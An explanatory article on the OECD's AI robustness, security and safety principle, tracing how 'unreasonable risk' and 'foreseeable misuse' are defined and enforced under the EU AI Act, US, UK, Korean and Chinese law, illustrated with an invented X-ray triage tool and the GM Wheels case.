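# Robustness and safety duties for AI: what "no unreasonable safety risk in foreseeable use" means and how it is tested

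## What the principle says

Robustness and safety duties for artificial intelligence (AI) require a system to keep working acceptably when conditions change or someone attacks it, and not to expose people to too much risk of harm. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have worded these duties in many ways. One of the most widely adopted versions is Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", of the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries.

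The AI Principles form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of the ten principles concern building and running trustworthy AI and apply to everyone involved. The other five are advice to governments on national policy. OECD ministers adopted the document in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it the next month. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had also signed up, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, according to the *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024). The OECD's Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and rewrote parts of the principles, including Principle 1.4, in May 2024.

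The main standard is in paragraph (a) of Principle 1.4, which has three parts:

- AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle".
- The standard applies "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".
- Under all of these, a system should "function appropriately" and should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks".

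Under paragraph (b), people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". Under paragraph (c), there should be measures, where technically feasible, to protect the integrity of information against false and misleading content while respecting freedom of expression.

### Basic terms and an example

This example and its figures are invented to illustrate the terms. A hospital uses an AI tool that reads 100,000 chest X-rays a year. Of these, 1,000 show a collapsed lung, which can kill a patient who waits too long. The tool moves suspected cases to the front of the queue of X-rays for doctors to read. It misses 50 of the 1,000, and 1 in 25 of the missed cases ends in serious harm.

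A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. Here it is the tool's failure to flag a collapsed lung, which leaves the patient waiting in the ordinary queue. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The tool misses 50 cases a year, and 1 in 25 of them ends in serious harm, which makes 2 serious harms a year. That is 2 per 100,000 X-rays, or 2 per 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. The second figure sounds a hundred times worse, though both describe the same two people, so anyone who states a risk has to say whether it is per X-ray or per patient with the condition.

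*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the figures above describe the tool with all its safeguards working, the residual risk of serious harm from missed cases is those two patients a year. If the hospital adds another safeguard, such as a deadline for a doctor to read every image, it has to estimate the residual risk again.

Engineers mostly use *robustness* to mean a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Security* is protection against people who deliberately try to alter, misuse or extract a system. Unlike a new scanner, an attacker may adapt to the hospital's defences.

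Official documents define "risk" differently. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) lists several definitions in its glossary. In the European Union's AI Act, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, also include good consequences, so the tool's "risk" would include the chance of faster treatment for 950 patients. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies cover only adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including those a company is linked to through its business partners.

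The meaning of "hazard" also varies. The OECD is developing a vocabulary for reporting accidents in which an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an AI incident is an event that did. OECD's *Name it to tame it* makes the same distinction. If the hospital's tool missed a collapsed lung but a nurse noticed in time, the miss would be a hazard, and if the patient was injured, it would be an incident. In the engineers' sense, the hazard exists from the day the hospital switches it on, even before the tool has missed anything.

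### The standard phrase by phrase

The Recommendation defines an AI system, its lifecycle and the people involved in it, but not "robust", "secure" or "safe". For those terms, readers have to turn to the OECD's explanatory material. The OECD web page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines robustness as the ability "to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks". This is broader than engineers' usual definition because it includes attacks as well as ordinary change. The 2026 guidance is broader still, since it expects work on security and robustness to make a system reliable, repeatable, reproducible and predictable as well as resilient against attack.

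The OECD discusses "secure" and "safe" together because safety can depend on security. Its example is a connected product, such as a car or a home appliance, which can become dangerous if its maker neglects digital security. Similarly, an intruder who can reorder the X-ray queue can injure patients. Most of the meaning of "safe" comes from the end of the sentence, where the test is the absence of unreasonable risk, so a system that is safe in this sense may still hurt someone.

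The phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle" means that the standard still applies long after release. The OECD's lifecycle phases are planning and design, work on data, model building, testing, release, operation and monitoring, and retirement. A tool that passed every test in its first year no longer meets the standard if it becomes unsafe in its third year.

For the X-ray tool, "normal use" might mean images of adult patients from the scanners it was designed for, with a doctor eventually reading every image. "Foreseeable use or misuse" also covers things the maker did not intend but could expect, such as a tired doctor treating an unflagged image as healthy. "Foreseeable" most naturally applies to both "use" and "misuse", and the OECD's own explanation refers to "foreseeable misuse". The 2024 version of Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, calls for safeguards against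 risks from uses outside the intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse. It does not limit these risks to foreseeable ones.

The phrase "other adverse conditions" also lacks the word "foreseeable". Read literally, it would cover anything that could go wrong in a hospital, however far-fetched. It is probably more sensible to read "unreasonable" as the limit, because a risk that is extremely small or that nobody could have anticipated is hard to call unreasonable. But the drafters did not say this explicitly.

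The requirement to "function appropriately" is separate from safety. If the maker set the tool to flag all 100,000 images, it would never miss a collapsed lung, but the queue would stay in its original order. The tool would add little danger but be useless for its purpose.

Most disputes would be about the remaining word, "unreasonable". It implies that some risk is acceptable, since the drafters could have written "no risk". Principle 1.4 gives no number or method for calculating how much, so nobody can tell from its text whether two serious harms a year are too many.

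### What changed in 2024

The OECD changed the end of paragraph (a) from "unreasonable safety risk" to "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Because of the "and/or", a security failure can now breach the standard even if it injures nobody, for instance if a thief copies the hospital's X-rays. The 2024 report's discussion of Principle 1.4 explains the other changes but not this one.

The paragraph on overriding and decommissioning was new. The OECD traced it to discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The summit focused on the most advanced systems, but the clause applies to all AI systems, including a modest one that sorts X-rays. The conditions for applying it are also looser than the standard in paragraph (a). "Undesired behaviour" need not harm anyone, and the Council neither defined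 the new phrase "undue harm" nor connected it to "unreasonable risk". The words "as appropriate" leave room to decide which systems need such a mechanism. The paragraph on information integrity was also new, which the OECD attributed to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

The OECD moved two other paragraphs from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5, on accountability, reasoning that they serve all the principles and not only safety. One was about traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given output. The other called for systematic risk management in every phase of the lifecycle.

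Because of the move, anyone who reads Principle 1.4 by itself will miss the method for achieving the result it describes. In 2019, the traceability paragraph opened with "To this end", which made record-keeping a means to safety, and risk management followed directly. The current text of 1.4 describes the result and provides for intervention when a system goes wrong, but the method is in the next principle. The Council did state that the principles belong together and should be considered as a whole. On the OECD's web page, the explanation below the 2024 text still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems robust, secure and safe.

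The Council also expanded the risk-management paragraph when moving it. The 2019 version listed privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The new version narrows "bias" to "harmful bias", adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and includes co-operation with suppliers and users. For the X-ray tool, this co-operation suggests a role for the scanner company and the doctors as well as the software's maker.

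### A borrowed threshold

According to the OECD's explanation of the principle, existing legal rules in fields such as consumer protection already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and governments, after consulting those concerned, must determine how far these rules apply to AI. The preamble of the Recommendation makes a similar point but adds that some existing frameworks may not suit AI and that governments may need to develop new ones.

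So the threshold in Principle 1.4 comes from outside the principle. For the X-ray tool, it would come from a country's law on medical devices, defective products and negligence, which do not all apply the same test. According to the explanation, different uses of AI bring different risks, some of which call for a higher standard of prevention, and protection has costs. This suggests weighing risk against the burden of reducing it, though the OECD gives no formula for doing so.

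There is a good case for borrowing the meaning of "unreasonable" from existing law. The Recommendation aims for a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and no single figure could suit X-ray tools, cars and chatbots. Courts and regulators have long experience of deciding what is unreasonable in a car or a medicine. But borrowing works only where suitable law exists. When the OECD reviewed progress in 2024, its only examples of laws against unreasonable safety risks from AI were about self-driving cars, in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. There is no such obvious body of law for general-purpose chatbots.

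Because the threshold is borrowed, it can also differ from country to country. Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, compared national AI rules and found that a "patchwork" of requirements puts Principle 1.4 into effect. Some rules are about testing, some about the safety of the system or its data, and others about licences or outright prohibitions. Even jurisdictions that impose the same kind of requirement differ in the details.

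OECD recommendations are not legally binding, even on governments, so the principle does not bind any company by itself. They express a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that sign up to do their best to carry them out. The Recommendation calls on "all AI actors" to apply the principles according to their roles. The term covers everyone with an active part in a system's lifecycle, so both the maker of the X-ray tool and a hospital that operates it could qualify. But a patient could not sue either of them for breaching Principle 1.4. Binding duties come from legislation and the general law of liability.

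The 2026 guidance links the AI Principles to the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which offer a softer way to hold companies to account. Under the guidelines, anyone may bring a complaint about a company to a government office called a National Contact Point, which offers conciliation or mediation, publishes a final statement and may make recommendations. The OECD describes the guidelines as voluntary and warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance. For security, safety and robustness, the guidance suggests that companies have testers attack the system in proportion to the risk, protect the model's files against theft, track performance against agreed measures, watch for changes in the incoming data, and have a way to switch the system off.

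### "Safe" and "robust" in other frameworks

Three other sets of voluntary guidance use the same vocabulary. One is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group advising the Commission presented about six weeks before the OECD adopted its principles. Another, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is the main American counterpart. NIST is revising it after a White House plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not to safety or robustness.

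The G7 group of large economies produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* for the makers of the most capable systems. The code builds on the *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, and the G7 wording in the table comes from a draft of those principles.

| Framework | "Robust" | "Safe" | How much risk is too much |
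|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Able to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including attacks | Free of unreasonable safety risk | "Unreasonable" risk, as other law identifies it |
| European Commission's expert group | One of three parts of trustworthy AI; covers technology and social setting | Has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong | No threshold; the aim is to minimise and prevent unintentional harm |
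| NIST | Keeps up its level of performance in varied circumstances | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Each organisation sets its own tolerance |
| G7 draft | An aim of testing, without a definition | An aim of testing, without a definition | "Unreasonable risks"; "substantial" risks to safety, security and human rights are unacceptable |

The European group uses robustness in a broad sense. It says trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and one of its seven more specific requirements, "technical robustness and safety", covers security, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. NIST uses robustness more narrowly to mean steady performance, and groups it with a system's validity and reliability. It puts resistance to attack under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". The G7 draft is closest to the OECD's text and explicitly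 builds on it, but its phrase "unreasonable risks" is not confined to safety or security.

These differences can change how a product is judged. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the X-ray tool performs badly on its images, but the software detects that the images are unfamiliar and leaves them all in the ordinary queue for a doctor. The tool is not robust by NIST's definition, because its performance has dropped, but it may well be safe. The European group would count the fallback in its favour. One could argue that the tool has overcome an adverse condition under the OECD's definition, which would leave the question of how much harm the longer wait does.

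A different tool might miss 50 cases in every 1,000 with any scanner, in any hospital. It would be robust under NIST's definition, but its safety would still depend on what happens to those 50 cases. A supplier that tested it only on images from different scanners could call it robust in NIST's sense, but the OECD's sense would also require testing it against attacks. A hospital that reads "robust" in a sales document needs to ask the supplier which of these definitions the tests used.

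## Which duties bind a given system

Principle 1.4 binds no company, so the legal duties of an AI system's maker or user come from other sources. Which duties apply depends on what the system does, where people sell or use it, who is responsible for it, and when it reached the market. Some come from older laws on cars, medical devices and consumer goods, which cover a product whether or not it contains AI.

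AI law has changed considerably since Giardini and colleagues compared national rules in July 2024. For China, they drew on regulations covering generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" (software that fabricates realistic media). For the United States, they drew on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an executive order and NIST's framework, none of which imposed a general duty on companies to make AI safe. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. California, New York and South Korea have since enacted AI laws, and the EU has amended and postponed parts of its AI Act.

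### Who must comply with the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies directly in every member state. It covers companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose output is used in the EU, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A Boston firm that sorts X-rays for a hospital in Lyon has to comply even if the software runs only on the firm's own servers.

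Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market. A deployer, who uses the system professionally, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. But a deployer can become a provider. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a hospital becomes one if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

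The original maker then has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the maker to provide technical documentation, warnings about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless the maker clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

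The Act bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems closely and leaves most others unregulated, apart from some transparency rules. The requirements on robustness and acceptable risk apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider first has to classify its product.

An AI system can fall into the high-risk category through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts, cars and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment. The third party is usually a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows official technical standards, but the system is still high-risk if the manufacturer does so. A system is not high-risk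 by this route if the product needs the outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The other route covers only particular uses within the eight areas listed in Annex III. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* summarises these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

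A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Providers cannot do this for systems that are high-risk under the product route. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose measurements that make a system look less risky than it is. They have room to do this because the EU has not prescribed a method for calculating the risk.

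### What counts as a safety component

A component is a "safety component" if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The 2024 Act did not define "safety function", and EU legislators decided that such a vague term could cover too many systems. Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to health, safety or property.

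The provider decides the intended purpose, so it has a lot of control over this part of the test, but much less over the part about failure. The European Union also added a paragraph that excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance and the like. The next paragraph still covers any of these systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house or a higher bill.

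Under the draft, a malfunction can be a missed detection, a false alarm, a delay or a gradual decline in performance. The danger must be more than theoretical. Suppose a manufacturer builds the X-ray sorting software into a scanner and advertises it as a way to save doctors' time. The software would probably still count as a safety component. If it misses a patient's collapsed lung, that patient stays in the ordinary queue but waits longer than before, because the software moves other patients ahead.

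The new text is less clear about property. The definition covers failures that endanger property, but the paragraph that brings excluded systems back into the category mentions only health and safety. A convenience feature that could flood an empty house might therefore fall outside the category, though a court could read the two provisions together and include it.

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* in May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. Much of the reasoning still applies because the legislators used similar language. But the Commission acknowledges in the opening chapter that the guidelines will not bind anyone even when final, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

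### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and set new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III
- **2 August 2028** for the products in Annex I

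Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and a ban on certain AI-generated sexual images followed on 2 December 2026.

A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, an X-ray tool first sold in March 2027 could still be on sale in 2030, but if the maker significantly redesigned it in 2029, the full requirements would apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

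This rule gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid improving them. Other laws still apply, however, so an older medical device has to meet medical device rules.

### Machinery and medical devices

Products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I must meet the Act's requirements as well as those of their own product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The safety requirements for AI in these products come through their own product law.

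The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are suitable standards for AI in machinery, a manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's standards. A robot maker's duties will therefore come from a different law and should be about as strict, though their strictness in practice depends on what the Commission writes.

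Medical devices stayed in Section A. The European Parliament had wanted to put the AI requirements for them into device law too, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of duties, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, favoured the Parliament's approach. To reduce the overlap, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection.

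This arrangement may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations that earn money from independent checks, objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council also has to agree before the law can change.

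### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into products such as chatbots. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

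Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

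These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not change them. Providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 55 does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how providers can meet the duties.

The two sets of rules can leave a gap. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that orders stock for a shop may be outside both annexes. If so, the company that built the agent has no duty under the Act to make it robust, though the maker of the underlying model may have duties under Article 55.

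### Penalties in the EU

The AI Act sets maximum fines at three levels, each expressed as a sum of money or a share of worldwide annual turnover. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 penalties fines deployer guide* gives them as:

- €35 million or 7% for using or selling prohibited AI
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other rules, including the high-risk requirements
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information

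The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, except for fines over prohibited AI. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can now be fined at most €3 million for breaching the high-risk requirements, instead of €15 million.

National authorities enforce most of the rules. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The office also supervises many systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model. For those systems, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

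EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces a provision that lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the national authority. A patient could therefore complain about the X-ray tool, but could claim compensation only under ordinary liability law.

### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its safety duties for AI come mostly from laws about particular products, some of which used the phrase "unreasonable risk" long before the OECD did.

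The Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as protecting the public from "unreasonable risk" of accidents and of death or injury in an accident. Carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal standards and must recall those with safety defects, including defects in driving software. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the government immediately if a product creates "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and looks for "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective.

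States have added laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, since the law sets no maximum, and faces fines of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its plan.

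New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than California's law by barring developers from releasing a powerful model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to follow California's law. The agreed version mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

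Federal law could override both. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked advisers to draft legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so a developer has to comply with a state law unless an act of Congress or a court ruling has displaced it.

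### Other countries and the Council of Europe

The United Kingdom has relied on its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles, starting with "safety, security and robustness", but these have no legal force. Binding duties come from laws on medical devices and product safety, and from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for self-driving vehicles.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's lifecycle. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices, must have a risk-management plan and human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

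China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to keep their services safe, stable and continuous. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Products such as medical devices have separate rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must take measures to promote the reliability of AI systems, which may include requirements for quality and security, and must have a framework for managing risks. The treaty binds governments, so it affects companies only through the laws that governments adopt.

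### The duties side by side

| Instrument | Who must comply | Safety or robustness duty | Binding force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Acceptable residual risk; "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding; fines | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Binding; fines | 2 August 2025 |
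| EU Machinery Regulation, AI requirements | Machinery manufacturers | Protection consistent with the AI Act | Binding once the Commission adopts them | By 2 August 2028 |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Mainly manufacturers | Risks acceptable when weighed against benefits to the patient | Binding | May 2021 |
| US Vehicle Safety Act | Mainly vehicle manufacturers | Meet standards and recall defective vehicles, to prevent "unreasonable risk" | Binding | 1966 |
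| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Makers, importers and sellers | Report any "unreasonable risk of serious injury or death" | Binding | 1972; this reporting duty since 1990 |
| US device law | Mainly manufacturers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | Binding | 1976 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks | Binding; fines | 1 January 2026 |
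| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans; report incidents | Binding; fines | 1 January 2027 |
| UK white paper | Existing regulators | AI should be robust, secure and safe | Not binding | 2023 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers of very large systems; providers of high-impact AI | Assess and reduce risks; have a risk-management plan | Binding; small fines | 22 January 2026 |
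| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services | Safe, stable and continuous service | Binding | August 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify it | Promote reliability; manage risks | Binding on parties | About three months after five ratifications |

In the EU, the hospital's X-ray tool is itself a medical device because its maker sells it separately for a medical purpose, so the definition of "safety component" does not matter here. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a notified body's assessment under EU device law, so the tool is high-risk by the product route. Its maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Medical Devices Regulation already applies, and the AI Act's requirements would normally apply from 2 August 2028.

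But the start date could be earlier. Annex III also includes systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage", and a tool that reorders X-rays in an emergency department might count as one. The Digital Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure to use when a system falls under both annexes, but not which start date applies. A cautious maker would prepare for 2 December 2027. If the revision of device law removes medical devices from the AI Act's direct scope, a tool regulated as a product will fall mainly under device law, and whether it also counts as emergency triage could matter more.

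In the United States, the FDA puts software that prioritises radiology images in the middle of its three risk classes. The maker usually has to show that its tool is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Californian and New York laws would almost certainly not apply, because an X-ray classifier needs far less computing power than a frontier model. In the United Kingdom and China the tool would come mainly under medical device law, and in South Korea it would probably also count as high-impact AI.

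## Which uses and misuses count as foreseeable

A maker's safety duties usually extend to some uses it never intended. The OECD's principle covers "foreseeable use or misuse", the AI Act covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and American courts have applied a similar test to trucks and cars. The maker has to plan for a foreseeable misuse even if the instructions forbid it, while responsibility for an unforeseeable one mostly passes to the user.

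### From intended purpose to abuse

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. Evidence of this purpose includes the instructions, sales material, the provider's public statements and the technical documentation. If the manual for the X-ray tool limits it to adults but the brochure shows a child beside the scanner, the brochure is also evidence of the intended purpose.

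Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term implies no blame. A doctor who runs a child's X-ray through a tool intended for adults, hoping to help the child sooner, is misusing it. So is a hospital whose bed-planning software reads the X-ray queue and counts patients near the back as ready to go home.

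The OECD's wording also has a middle category, "foreseeable use", which the AI Act lacks. It might cover something the maker neither planned nor ruled out, such as X-rays of patients too ill to stand when the manual mentions only standing patients. Under the AI Act, that is either part of the intended purpose or a misuse, and the provider has to assess the risks either way.

Misuse is foreseeable if a provider could reasonably have expected it. A provider therefore cannot escape the duty just because it never thought about children. Misuse that nobody could reasonably have expected is not covered, even if it was conceivable, and the AI Act has no name for it.

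The Act sets no minimum probability for a misuse to count as foreseeable, so even a rare one can qualify, as when one nurse in a thousand uploads the wrong patient's image. The provider accounts for frequency later, when it estimates the risk.

### What the provider must do about misuse

Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The instructions must describe foreseeable misuses that could cause harm, and human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise the risks from such misuse. These duties do not yet apply, but EU medical device law already requires the X-ray tool's maker to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse.

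Article 9 requires the provider to adopt measures against the risks it identified under paragraph 2(a), which mentions only the intended purpose. Read literally, the article requires a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse but not necessarily to reduce them. The legislators probably didn't intend this, because Recital 65, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of the Act, refers to "implementing" measures against foreseeable misuse.

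Under the same recital, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the AI system specific additional training, although providers are encouraged to consider it where necessary and appropriate. The maker of the X-ray tool would not have to collect thousands of children's X-rays and retrain its model on them, and could instead have the software check each patient's age. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

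### The Wheels case

American courts dealt with expected misuse long before AI. A leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call the Wheels case. It concerned the Vehicle Safety Act, which required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects.

General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years with an optional three-piece wheel made by Kelsey-Hayes. Some of the wheels cracked and failed suddenly. After the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident in 1968, government investigators concluded that the wheels were defective. GM replied that owners had abused the trucks by loading them with heavy campers, and that the wheels were suitable for anyone who kept to the weight limits in the owner's manual.

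In 1969 GM sent letters to 280,000 owners warning them about overloading. It later offered free replacement wheels for the estimated 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies. The government wanted notices for the rest as well, and sued when GM refused. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported a total of 436 failures.

The lower court ruled that a large number of failures amounted to a defect, whatever the cause. GM argued that only failures within its specified limits should count. The appeals court rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes "ordinary abuse", meaning abuse that is reasonably foreseeable. It excluded failures from ordinary wear and from "gross abuse", meaning abuse the maker could not have foreseen.

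The court reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect ordinary drivers, including careless ones who neglect their tyres. GM's own lawyer had acknowledged during the investigation that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But the court thought the word "unreasonable" in the Act called for a commonsense balance between safety and cost. It would not call a wheel defective for collapsing under four times its specified load and twice the load anyone could realistically expect.

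GM's own conduct was part of the evidence about what loads it could expect. A metal plate on every truck gave a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. An owner who trusted the plate could exceed the real limit by up to 36%. The weight charts in the manual left out the Kelsey-Hayes wheels. A 1965 brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a large camper and towing a motorboat. Many owners reported that dealers had assured them such loads were fine.

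Once the government showed a significant number of failures in a part meant to last as long as the truck, the court would presume that they came from normal use or ordinary abuse. GM then had to prove gross abuse. This mattered because most of the owners' statements contained little about how they had loaded their trucks, which made gross abuse harder to prove.

Some of the owners had clearly carried far more than the limit, so the court did not rule outright against GM but sent the case back for a trial on whether this was gross abuse. The ruling concerned notices to owners, not compensation, and the judges stressed that common-law rules on fault did not control it. Later cases between the government and GM dealt with when a failure creates an "unreasonable risk".

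### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

The newest statutory test of foreseeability, in Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union added it along with two bans. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the law through it, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had seen a gap in how existing law dealt with deepfakes.

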